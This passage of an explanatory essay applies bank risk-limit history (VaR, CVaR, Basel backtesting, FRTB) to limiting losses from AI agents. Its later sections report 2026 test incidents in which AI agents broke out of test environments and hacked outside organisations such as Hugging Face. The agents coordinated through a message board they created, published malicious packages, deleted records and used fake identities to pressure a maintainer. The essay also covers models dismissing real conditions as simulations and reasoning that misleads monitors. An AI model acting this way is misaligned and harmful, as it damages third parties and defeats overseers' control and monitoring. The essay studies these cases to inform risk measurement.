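| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should therefore stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The test also counts a loss as one exception whether it exceeds VaR by $1 or $1 billion. The Committee told supervisors to worry more about large excesses but did not quantify this.

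The number of exceptions also doesn't measure how much risk a bank is taking. The software firm Northstar Risk points out in *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) that a bank which doubles all its positions doubles both its VaR and its losses, so it has as many exceptions as before. Similarly, a per-run CVaR limit doesn't capture the increase in total risk when an agent's workload grows.

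The Committee anticipated distribution shift. It wrote that no VaR model is immune to changes in market behaviour, because all of them rely on the past. It also allowed supervisors to respond differently to a cluster of exceptions that follows a major "regime shift", but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

The American market for mortgage securities began to collapse in mid-2007. The table combines counts that Deutsche Bank (2019) gave in its annual reports with Northstar's counts from other banks' regulatory filings. The counts aren't fully comparable, because only some banks include trading during the day.

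| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | 99% | 2–3 | 12 | 35 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2–3 | 9 | 25 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2–3 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2–3 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 27 | |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 4 | |

UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a news report from that year. They were its first since 1998. The finance scholar Philippe Jorion puts UBS's losses on mortgage-backed securities in 2007 at $19 billion.

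UBS's nearly nine years without an exception reflected a large safety margin in calm markets. A correct 99% VaR gets through a single year without an exception only about 8% of the time, so UBS's VaR must have been well above the true figure. O'Brien and Szerszen found the same at the five banks they studied, where average VaR before June 2007 was roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days.

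VaR margins that had seemed excessive before the crisis were far too small during it. Average VaR more than doubled at three of the five banks but still covered only 40–70% of the true 1% loss. These ratios imply that the true 1% loss grew about sixfold or more. At the other two banks, VaR covered at most 30% of the true 1% loss. Across the five banks, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 10% of days.

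Over the whole period, before and during the crisis, four of the five banks had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%. Their VaR was about right on average over most of a decade, but almost all the exceptions fell in the crisis. A guarantee about the long-run exception rate, like that of the adaptive method described earlier, would allow the same clustering.

Campbell's survey of large banks in *The risk of value-at-risk* found that VaR rose sharply in 2008, but mostly in the last quarter, after Lehman had failed. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a GARCH model, which reacts quickly to recent volatility. It still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster as theirs had.

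The same study contains the most direct evidence on CVaR. O'Brien and Szerszen combined the GARCH model with extreme value theory to estimate the average loss beyond VaR. The estimates were reasonably close before the crisis but too low during it. A bank that used CVaR in 2007 would therefore probably have underestimated its tail losses, even though CVaR was the right quantity to measure.

Setting capital at three times VaR protected banks from some of these errors. Deutsche Bank's 35 exceptions in 2008 amount to about one trading day in seven. Under a normal distribution, its VaR would have had to be about twice as large to be correct, and the red-zone penalty raises required capital by only a third. But capital of three times VaR can absorb a true VaR that is twice the reported one. Because the capital requirement had some slack even though VaR was badly wrong, there is good reason to build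 slack into a control from the start.

Exceptions were also a poor guide to which banks were in danger. In 2007, Lehman had fewer than a third of the expected exceptions, and it went bankrupt the following year. *Exceptions to the rule*, a trade-press article, concludes that exceptions cannot be used to predict bank failures or distress. This is unsurprising because VaR covers only trading positions, and a bank can also fail when its lenders withdraw funding.

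### March 2020

Banks had had a decade to improve their models before the pandemic crash. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, by Federal Reserve economists Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), reports 57 exceptions at nine of the largest American banks in the first quarter of 2020. That is an average of 6.3 per bank, while a correct VaR would have produced about 0.6.

On its worst day in 2020, the S&P 500 share index fell by 12%, compared with 6% on a 1-in-100 day in the 2007–2009 crisis. The VIX, an index of expected share volatility, rose by as much as 24.9 points in a day, compared with 7 on a 1-in-100 day in the earlier period. These comparisons somewhat understate the earlier crisis because they set the worst day of 2020 against a 1-in-100 day rather than the worst day of 2008.

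To find out whether the banks' models were to blame, Abboud and colleagues applied several standard models to a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best models had six exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11. Even the best one had been fitted to different conditions: its estimated sensitivity to recent shocks rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during the crash. Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused the exceptions more than bad modelling did. That is a fair defence of the modellers, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the limit, because losses exceeded VaR about ten times as often as intended.

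American regulators first froze the capital multiple at its level from the end of 2019, then excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. Without this relief, required capital for trading risk would have risen by $3.3 billion. The *market risk faq* from the OCC, a US bank regulator, says that supervisors generally consider whether a regime shift has occurred, such as a natural disaster or an abnormal change in interest rates. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) also let banks offset the effect of the new exceptions.

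The exceptions made the banks look worse off than they were. They are based on what a bank would have lost by holding the previous evening's positions all day. At the largest banks, profits on new trades more than covered these losses, because customers were trading heavily. In 2008, trading had largely stopped, so banks had no such income to offset their losses.

### Two repairs and what they leave out

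After 2008 the Basel Committee rewrote its rules for trading risk in a reform called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). For banks that use their own models, it replaces 99% VaR with CVaR, which bankers call expected shortfall, at β = 0.975. It also requires these banks to calibrate CVaR to a period of stress, which is the 12 months in which their current positions would have lost the most, looking back to at least 2007.

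Replacing VaR at 0.99 with CVaR at 0.975 noticeably changes the capital requirement only if the tail is heavy. With a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. With a Pareto tail, CVaR is about 10% higher than VaR if the index is 3 and about 26% higher if it is 2.

The next table shows the two repairs separately for four invented portfolios, with losses in millions of dollars. The calm and stressed data each cover 250 days.

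| Daily losses | VaR, calm data | CVaR, calm data | VaR, stressed data | CVaR, stressed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 10 in calm markets and 30 in stress | 23 | 23 | 70 | 70 |
| 200 on one day in 250, in calm and stress alike | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 200 on two days in 250, but only in stress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 200 in a kind of crisis found in neither data set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

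Only the stressed data make a difference for the ordinary portfolio. For the portfolio with one large loss a year, the bank needs CVaR, because VaR doesn't measure losses that occur on fewer than 1% of days. If the large losses occur only in a crisis, the bank needs both CVaR and stressed data, though neither helps with a crisis unlike any on record.

Deutsche Bank had the last of these problems in 2008. It used separate stress tests to set its internal capital target and updated the scenarios that year to reflect 2007 and early 2008, but in several cases the market moves of late 2008 were still larger. In early 2020, ten-year US Treasury yields fell by more than twice as much as in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario, published that February. The spread on an index of safer corporate bonds rose by less than in the scenario, so a stress scenario can be severe enough for one market but too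 mild for another.

The reform also lengthens the horizon for assets that are hard to sell, from the basic ten days up to 120 for the least liquid risks. Banks scale the loss by the square root of time, so a ten-day loss of $10 million counts as $20 million at 40 days. This scaling is right if daily losses are independent. If bad days follow one another, the true figure can approach $40 million.

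Longer horizons address a failure at Deutsche Bank, whose scenarios had not allowed for how hard it became to sell convertible bonds, loans and credit derivatives. But the horizons are fixed in advance, while the time a sale takes depends on how many others are selling.

### Few banks use the new measure

CVaR has barely been tested as a binding limit because countries have been slow to adopt it. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* gives January 2023 as the effective date of its testing rules, but banks aren't bound by the rules until their country adopts them.

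In June 2026 the European Commission adopted adjusted market risk capital rules for banks, to apply for three years from January 2027. They include a multiplier to offset the extra capital that some banks would need (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*). The Commission wanted to see how the United States and Britain would proceed, and Parliament or EU governments had up to six months to object (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*). Permanent changes may follow (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

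In May 2026, the American proposal still had no implementation date (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In September, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, was struggling to match the American changes (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*). Market risk experts told Wilkes that small differences in the American rules add up to a stronger incentive for banks to use their own models.

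Even where the new rules apply, a bank can avoid modelling CVaR by choosing the standardised approach, a formula with risk weights that regulators set. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both did so. In November, risk managers expected the planned revisions to increase the use of internal models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). The next crisis may therefore provide little evidence about how well banks' own CVaR estimates hold up.

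### When the limit moves the market

In papers from 2004 and 2009, which O'Brien and Szerszen discuss, Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand argue that risk limits can themselves make markets less stable.

Suppose many banks hold similar assets, and each holds as much as its VaR limit allows. If volatility rises by 10%, each bank has to sell about 9% of its positions. If these sales move prices enough to raise volatility by another 5%, the banks must sell again, which adds 2.5%, and so on, until volatility has risen by about 20%. If each round of sales instead raised volatility by as much as the previous rise, the selling would continue until someone without a limit stepped in to buy.

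Each bank's model could fit its data accurately and still fail, because the data came mostly from days when few banks had to sell. Enforcing the limit changes the loss distribution, but Rockafellar and Uryasev's framework assumes that it doesn't. Replacing VaR with CVaR does not help, since both rise with volatility.

O'Brien and Szerszen question whether this happened in 2007–2008. VaR rose at all five banks together, which fits the argument, but the rise took months, and they doubt that such a slow adjustment could cause strong feedback. This is reasonable evidence against a rapid spiral at these banks, though it doesn't rule out a gradual one. They also cite Tobias Adrian and Shin, who found that the VaR of large institutions follows market volatility with a lag and argue that this makes banks take more risk in good times and less in bad ones.

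A model that reacts quickly, such as GARCH, measures risk better than historical simulation when markets change, but a limit based on it would force banks to sell sooner. The slow models of 2007 were inaccurate, but their slowness may have made them less destabilising.

Supervisors have mostly responded by making capital requirements less sensitive to current markets. Under the American rules in force in 2020, required capital was a multiple of the sum of current VaR and stressed VaR. Suppose current VaR rises from $10 million to $30 million in a crisis while stressed VaR stays at $30 million. With a multiple of 3, required capital rises from $120 million to $180 million. If exceptions push the multiple to 4, it rises to $240 million.

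The reformed rules use only the stressed figure, which stays at the same level. The remaining problem is the count of exceptions, as *FRTB Special report 2020* (2020) also notes. A high count can still raise the new multiple from 1.5 to 2, and a trading desk with too many exceptions can lose permission to use its own model. Supervisors may waive both penalties in a crisis.

The largest banks traded more in March 2020, although regulators feared that higher capital requirements would make banks withdraw from markets and lend less. But VaR exceptions affect the capital multiple only after the quarter ends, and regulators had frozen the multiple by then, so the episode does not show how banks would have responded to the full penalty.

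### What carries over to AI

A bank knows by the evening how much money its trading positions gained or lost, and it records about 250 of these daily results a year. An AI developer may have far more runs, but its loss records are often late or incomplete. Banks can also apply past market moves to their current positions, whereas a developer cannot test a changed agent by replaying old runs. The traffic-light test misses a doubling of exceptions 44% of the time even with complete daily records, so a developer with partial records should expect to do worse.

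Stressed calibration seems worth copying. If attacks cause most of the worst outcomes, as in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a developer could calculate CVaR from attacked sessions alone. The result would stay the same if attacks became more common, just as a bank's stressed CVaR does when volatility rises. It would not account for new kinds of attack. Most developers also have no records of attacks comparable to banks' data from 2008, so they would have to stage the attacks themselves.

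AI developers would also need to decide in advance when to excuse a breach. Bank supervisors could forgive the exceptions of March 2020 because the banks were solvent and could afford the losses. If AI developers excused failures whenever conditions were unusual, they would excuse many of the failures their framework was meant to prevent.

Limits can change behaviour in AI too. If a hundred hospitals use the same model and each must switch it off when its estimated CVaR exceeds a budget, one alarming incident could make them all switch it off on the same day. The limit itself would then cause a joint failure. Staggered shutdowns or a tested manual fallback would reduce this risk.

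The capital multiple is the hardest part to transfer from banking to AI agents. A company whose agent has a CVaR of $10,500 per run could hold three times that amount in reserve and pay for losses even if the estimate proved far too low. But a reserve can't remedy the irreversible harms discussed earlier, so the margin for those has to come from fewer permissions or a lower tail budget, set before deployment.

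## What deployed AI systems have shown

AI developers have published nothing like the banks' daily record of losses. The closest evidence comes from tests repeated on successive models and from several incidents in 2026. Almost all of those incidents happened during testing, with safeguards off and access to the real internet, so they do not represent ordinary use. They still show how losses can change when a developer replaces a model, gives it more resources or runs it in conditions nobody planned for.

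### A new model on the same test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the simulated 32-step corporate network attack mentioned earlier, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version finished in six of ten. The news site TokenFeed reports that the newer version also completed, in three of ten attempts, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

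The size of this change depends on how one scores the loss. If every step counts equally, the average loss rose by about 40% from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview. If only a finished attack does damage, the loss was zero in every Opus 4.6 attempt and reached the maximum in three of the first Mythos Preview's ten attempts. A developer who used the second score would have seen no sign in Opus 4.6's losses that the next model might finish the attack.

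The rise from three completions to six is weaker evidence. With ten attempts each, two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A new model can also improve by different amounts on different tasks. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easiest group of hacking challenges and from 15% to 30% on the next. Success therefore rose by a factor of 4.5 in one group and 2 in the other, so a developer scaling up an old risk estimate would have no single factor that fits both.

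These tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to attack. AISI has also measured how often models attack targets that nobody asked them to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra attacked such targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with cyber safeguards off.

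Suppose a company set its limit using Sol, and one Sol run in 1,000 loses $100,000, the most a run can lose. CVaR at β = 0.99 is then $10,000, within a budget of $12,000. If the company switches to Astra, and Astra causes these losses 4.6 times as often, CVaR rises to about $46,000. Sol's CVaR would have had to be below about $2,600 for Astra's to stay within the budget. This estimate assumes that a ratio measured in simulations without safeguards also applies to much rarer failures in deployment, which nobody has shown. The density-ratio bound gives the same $46,000, but the company can learn the ratio only by testing Astra.

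At the attack rates AISI measured, CVaR at β = 0.99 might not change. Both models attacked in more than 1% of runs, so if every attack counts as the maximum loss, Sol's worst 1% of runs already consisted entirely of attacks.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to a result quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

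Both sets of results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Suppose deployment mixes situations like those in AISI's test and those in OpenAI's 48% test. If failures in both cause equal loss, switching to Astra raises the average loss only if more than about two-thirds of the situations resemble AISI's. If failures of AISI's kind cause ten times as much loss, the threshold falls to about 17%. Whether the upgrade made things safer therefore depends on how common each kind of situation is in deployment and how much loss its failures cause, which neither test measures.

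### The same model with more resources

Risk can also change while the model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of "non-model gains", which are improvements that don't come from the underlying model.

Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computing power while it works on a task. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from resources the developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

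AISI's results support the point about computing power. In the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more tokens. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

An attacker can also make more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds without changing the CVaR per attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, all ten attempts in a test would usually fail, but an attacker who made 100 would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

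Goemans and colleagues argue that developers will find such gains increasingly hard to anticipate before release, partly because good designs for the software around a model spread freely once people know them. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. That was misuse of a released product, unlike the incidents of 2026. They want developers to ask what someone could get a model to do with given resources and time, and to keep monitoring after release.

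Goemans and colleagues wrote a position paper, and its examples do not show how much each kind of gain adds to the risk of severe harm. They also accept that controls on the model itself remain necessary. But their argument implies that a measured CVaR describes a model with a particular computing budget and set of tools, so a developer should record these along with the model version and measure again when any of them changes.

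### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of Sol and an internal research model it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, accessed credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also got into other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of a second, unnamed service.

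*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents came to do this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board joined in.

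Testing agents one at a time would probably have missed this, because agents joined after reading messages from others. The message board, which the agents had created themselves, acted as a common shock. The model also mattered a great deal. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. It reported a fourth case in September. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

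- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model gained access to one outside system and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.
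- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but another configuration error prevented this. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's data.

All four tests came from the same outside partner, so these cases are not independent evidence about how often such things happen.

AISI had an incident in late July during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting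 harm.

### Whether an earlier loss function would have counted them

A company that set a tail limit before July 2026 could reasonably have defined the loss in several ways. The table applies three of these definitions to these incidents.

| Incident | Harm to users of a released product | Harm to an outside organisation | Any unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | None reported | Yes | Yes |
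| Anthropic's four cases | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's 122 runs | None reported | None found | Yes |

The first definition is the natural one for a limit that governs release, and it gives a loss of zero throughout. A limit that applied only after release would also not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI now requires its safeguards for Astra to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, during development as well as before deployment.

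A loss function that counted harm to outsiders would have captured the break-ins, but only after they happened. OpenAI reported earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages and gained unsanctioned internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents brought down an internal service, and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses before resuming the tests on 7 July. If the loss function had given even a small score to unsanctioned internet access, measured losses would have started rising about six weeks before the breach. Methods for extrapolating from smaller losses to larger ones need this kind of data.

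Counting every unsanctioned action is a broader measure, but it requires someone to decide in advance what is allowed. AISI intended its agents to attack only the simulated network, but OpenAI points out that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed. The fake identities were clearly unacceptable, but milder actions would be harder to score consistently.

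### Tests that models recognise

The Mythos 5 break-in shows that a model can behave worse when it mistakes real conditions for a test. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case a CVaR estimated from testing would be too low.

Anthropic at first took this reasoning at face value but later concluded that it was biased. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's written reasoning about its situation may therefore be a poor guide to why it acts.

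The most recent measurements also come from Anthropic's September assessment, which used software to simulate hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

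The models correctly identified the environment in these exercises as simulated, which makes it hard to infer a rate of harm in deployment. Suppose a model does harm in 40% of the runs it treats as simulations and in no others. If it treats 80% of test runs as simulations, the test shows a rate of 32%. In deployment, the rate could be zero if the model always recognised real systems, or 40% if it never did. Anthropic adds that its software is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that the company doesn't know how often comparable conditions arise in use.

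A simulation can also fail to reproduce a known danger. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including messages left by other agents, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. Anthropic had also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, and that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. A clean result for the production models is therefore weak evidence about how a version with different training would behave.

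A model's written reasoning can also distort the record of losses. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 break-in to a monitor that reviews runs afterwards, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. Without the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A company that relied on this monitor to record losses would have missed one of its worst cases.

Controls had mixed results too. The anti-hacking filters that Anthropic uses in released products would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate classifier that checks coding agents' actions would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A developer who had tested that classifier only on the first two models would have overestimated how well it worked on the third. Still, the anti-hacking filters are a good reason to expect fewer break-ins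 in ordinary use than in these tests.

Some problems appear only after testing ends. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it deployed Mythos Preview widely within the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in later monitored internal use. The review was too short to properly test long runs with network access, which were the runs Anthropic was worried about.

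### Missing denominators and severities

Calculating CVaR requires the total number of runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Most accounts of incidents omit this number. Anthropic's account is rare in including it, but the incident rate still depends heavily on which runs one counts.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The search missed some transcripts, including that of a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the first rate. If each incident counts as the maximum loss, the two CVaRs at β = 0.99 differ by the same factor.

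Few of the 481 million transcripts can have combined a hacking task with an accidental internet connection, so the rate under those conditions is probably far higher than either figure. A developer can't estimate the risk of an ordinary deployment from either rate without knowing how often such conditions arise, and nobody has reported that.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. For Sol, the available figures are:

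| Test | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's incident | Unsanctioned action on the real internet | 3% (one of 35) |
| AISI's simulated attacks | Attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% |
| AISI's study of cheating | Attempt to break the rules or exceed the scope of the task | 12.6% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |

(The cheating figure comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which also reports that every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time.)

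Public incident databases don't solve this problem, because they have no fixed unit for what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists AISI's ten runs and 19 actions as a single incident. The OECD's monitor, which classifies news reports, has an entry for the launch of Astra itself, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), under a label that covers both incidents and hazards. The reported number of agents can also change. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of roughly 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible, although the damage to Hugging Face was the same whichever number is used.

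The known incidents are also a selected sample. AISI discovered its own because general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic, and it is now auditing older tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Anthropic found its cases by searching for them. A company that searches less will report fewer incidents, even if its models behave no better. But serious incidents attract attention, so the published cases may make the typical failure look worse than it is.

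A measure of severity is also missing. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published risk estimates mostly measure what models can do. They regard capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose results should be in units of harm and likelihood. Without an agreed scale of harm, nobody can say whether four stolen code repositories are worse than one deleted user account, or by how much. I know of no published CVaR for a deployed AI agent, and these gaps are enough to explain why.

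AISI's incident comes closest to providing the data, because AISI reports the number of runs (122) and catalogued the actions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, gives seven actions for the most severe run. If the loss is the number of unsanctioned actions, CVaR at β = 0.99 is about six, almost entirely because of that run. If the loss is harm that AISI could find, CVaR is zero. The agents would therefore have failed a CVaR limit of five actions but passed one set in dollars.
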